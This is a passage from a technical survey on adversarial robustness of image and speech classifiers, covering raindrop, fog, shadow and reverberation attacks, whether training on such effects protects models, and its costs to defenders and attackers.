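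As a rough calculation, if each video contained 20 different arrangements of drops, all equally likely to cause an error, the chance of an error per arrangement would have to fall from 11.9% to 5.7% for everyday photographs, from 3.8% to 1.6% for Chinese signs and from 4.4% to 2.3% for German signs to produce the rates in the table. By this estimate, training cut the errors from real drops by about half or slightly more on all three collections, even though the everyday photographs look far worse in the table. The calculation ignores differences between pictures, so it is only a guide.

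The gains from retraining steering networks on fog and a robot model on varied colours look more impressive, but they come from less strict tests than the shadow result. Machiraju and Balasubramanian tested their networks with fog from the same generator, and Watanabe and colleagues tested their robot with a lamp that a search had already found. In the shadow test, the attacker started a new search against the retrained classifier. A new search against the retrained robot model might also find a different lamp that works.

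### A speaker recogniser that had probably trained on echoes

The AdvReverb attack by Chen and colleagues was an unintended test of this kind of training. It made a speaker recogniser that had very likely trained on simulated reverberation name the attacker's chosen speaker in 97% of attempts. The recogniser was a ready-made version of ECAPA-TDNN from *SpeechBrain* (2021), a free toolkit for speech software.

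*ECAPA-TDNN* (2020), which introduced this design, describes making six altered copies of every training recording, one of them with room echo. Dawalatabad and colleagues trained their version with SpeechBrain. Two of their six kinds of alteration included echo, made by convolving the speech with randomly chosen room impulse responses, the operation that AdvReverb imitates.

The attacked model may be a different release from the one in the 2021 paper. Dawalatabad and colleagues report an equal error rate of 0.69% for their version, while Chen and colleagues give 0.8% for the one they attacked. Idiap's *VoxCeleb Dataset*, a page of test results from a Swiss research institute, also lists 0.8% as the reference figure for ECAPA-TDNN. Both papers describe training with echoes, so the attacked release was very probably trained with them too.

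If so, training on ordinary echoes did not stop attackers from finding a harmful one. This is unsurprising, because AdvReverb's filters change from one speech sound to the next, and even a large set of fixed rooms contains very few of the echoes an attacker can make this way.

The 97% success rate doesn't show that training with echoes was useless, because nobody attacked an otherwise identical recogniser trained without them. The success rate would be a poor measure in any case, because Chen and colleagues relaxed the limits on the attack until it succeeded about 95% of the time. A fairer test would be to train two copies of the recogniser, one with echoes and one without, and compare how far the attacker had to depart from an ordinary echo to reach the same success rate. If the attacks on the echo-trained copy sounded noticeably worse, the training would have given some protection.

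Training on AdvReverb's own altered echoes would be a more direct defence. Chen and colleagues didn't test this, but they call it promising because a recogniser might learn the fine differences between real and altered echoes. They also caution that the developer would have to generate the attacks and retrain the model, and that an attacker could then adapt to the new version.

### Does protection against one effect carry over to another?

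Norm-bounded adversarial training is the standard defence against added noise, but in the raindrop study it did not protect an image classifier from simulated raindrops. The study compared two versions of Inception-ResNet-v2, one of which had trained on noise. A noise attack designed on another network fooled the ordinary version 43.2% of the time and the noise-trained version 18.8%. Simulated raindrops fooled the ordinary version 47.6% of the time and the noise-trained version 52.4%.

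The results for weather are mixed. In the CURE-TSR experiment, norm-bounded training improved accuracy over ordinary training by about 6 points in severe haze and almost 29 points in moderately thick haze (level 3). It reduced accuracy by 4 to 6 points in rain and by up to 14 points on pictures with faded colours. The haze result can't be assumed to hold for fog in other kinds of pictures, because it comes from a single collection of signs on which ordinary training did unusually badly.

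Training the deepfake detectors in *DeePen* on a simple echo did not help them against reverberation, even though both are kinds of echo. The published tests on shadows don't cover whether protection carries over from one shape to another. Zhong and colleagues both retrained and tested their classifiers with triangles, although nine-sided shadows had already been more effective against the original classifiers. This gap matters because an attacker who knows what the training covered would naturally try something else first.

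In the CURE-TSR results, training on light snow improved a classifier's performance in heavy snow, even though the heavy snow hid much more of the sign. Protection seems to extend more easily to a stronger version of the same effect than to a different effect, but the evidence for this comes from small models that classify traffic signs.

### What training costs the defender and the attacker

Training on natural variation can lower or raise accuracy on ordinary inputs. Training on raindrops lowered the accuracy of the classifier of everyday photographs from 76.1% to 73.4%, but it improved the two sign classifiers by about 1.5 points each, which surprised the researchers. Varying a property in training is harmless only if that property doesn't matter for the task. The robot that had trained on varied colours had trouble telling colours apart on a real arm, which is a serious problem for a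 machine that has to pick up the red cup.

Shadow training did much less harm. On German signs, it caused about nine extra mistakes per 10,000 ordinary signs, which may be due to chance. Among 10,000 signs with a tuned shadow, it prevented about 1,600 mistakes. If the nine extra mistakes are real, training prevents more mistakes than it causes once more than about one sign in 180 carries a tuned shadow. No road has that many attacked signs, so the main reason for this training is to handle natural shadows. Zhong and colleagues didn't report how much retraining improved the classifiers' performance on natural shadows.

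Random variation also takes little computation to produce. With 10,000 training signs, each round of training requires rendering 10,000 shadows. Searching for a harmful shadow on every sign would take about 1.3 million renderings per round at the original 127 queries per sign, and 4.7 million once the classifier had become as hard to fool as the retrained one. Picking the worst of ten random shadows for each sign would take 100,000 renderings and is a sensible compromise, though less thorough than the attacker's own search.

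The published query counts leave out failed attacks, so they understate how much the training adds to the attacker's work. If an attacker gives up on a sign after 2,000 queries, each success against US signs would take about 126 queries before the training and 2,240 afterwards, including queries from failed attacks. That is an 18-fold increase, compared with the ninefold increase in the table.

How much that matters depends on where the attacker makes the queries. An online service can limit them, and a limit of a few hundred per customer would stop many attacks on the retrained model that would have succeeded on the old one. Someone with a copy of a small sign classifier can quickly run 2,000 queries on an ordinary computer and use only the finished shadow on the road. A developer who expects attackers to have a copy of the model should rerun the search after every retraining, with more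 restarts than before and with effects that the training left out.
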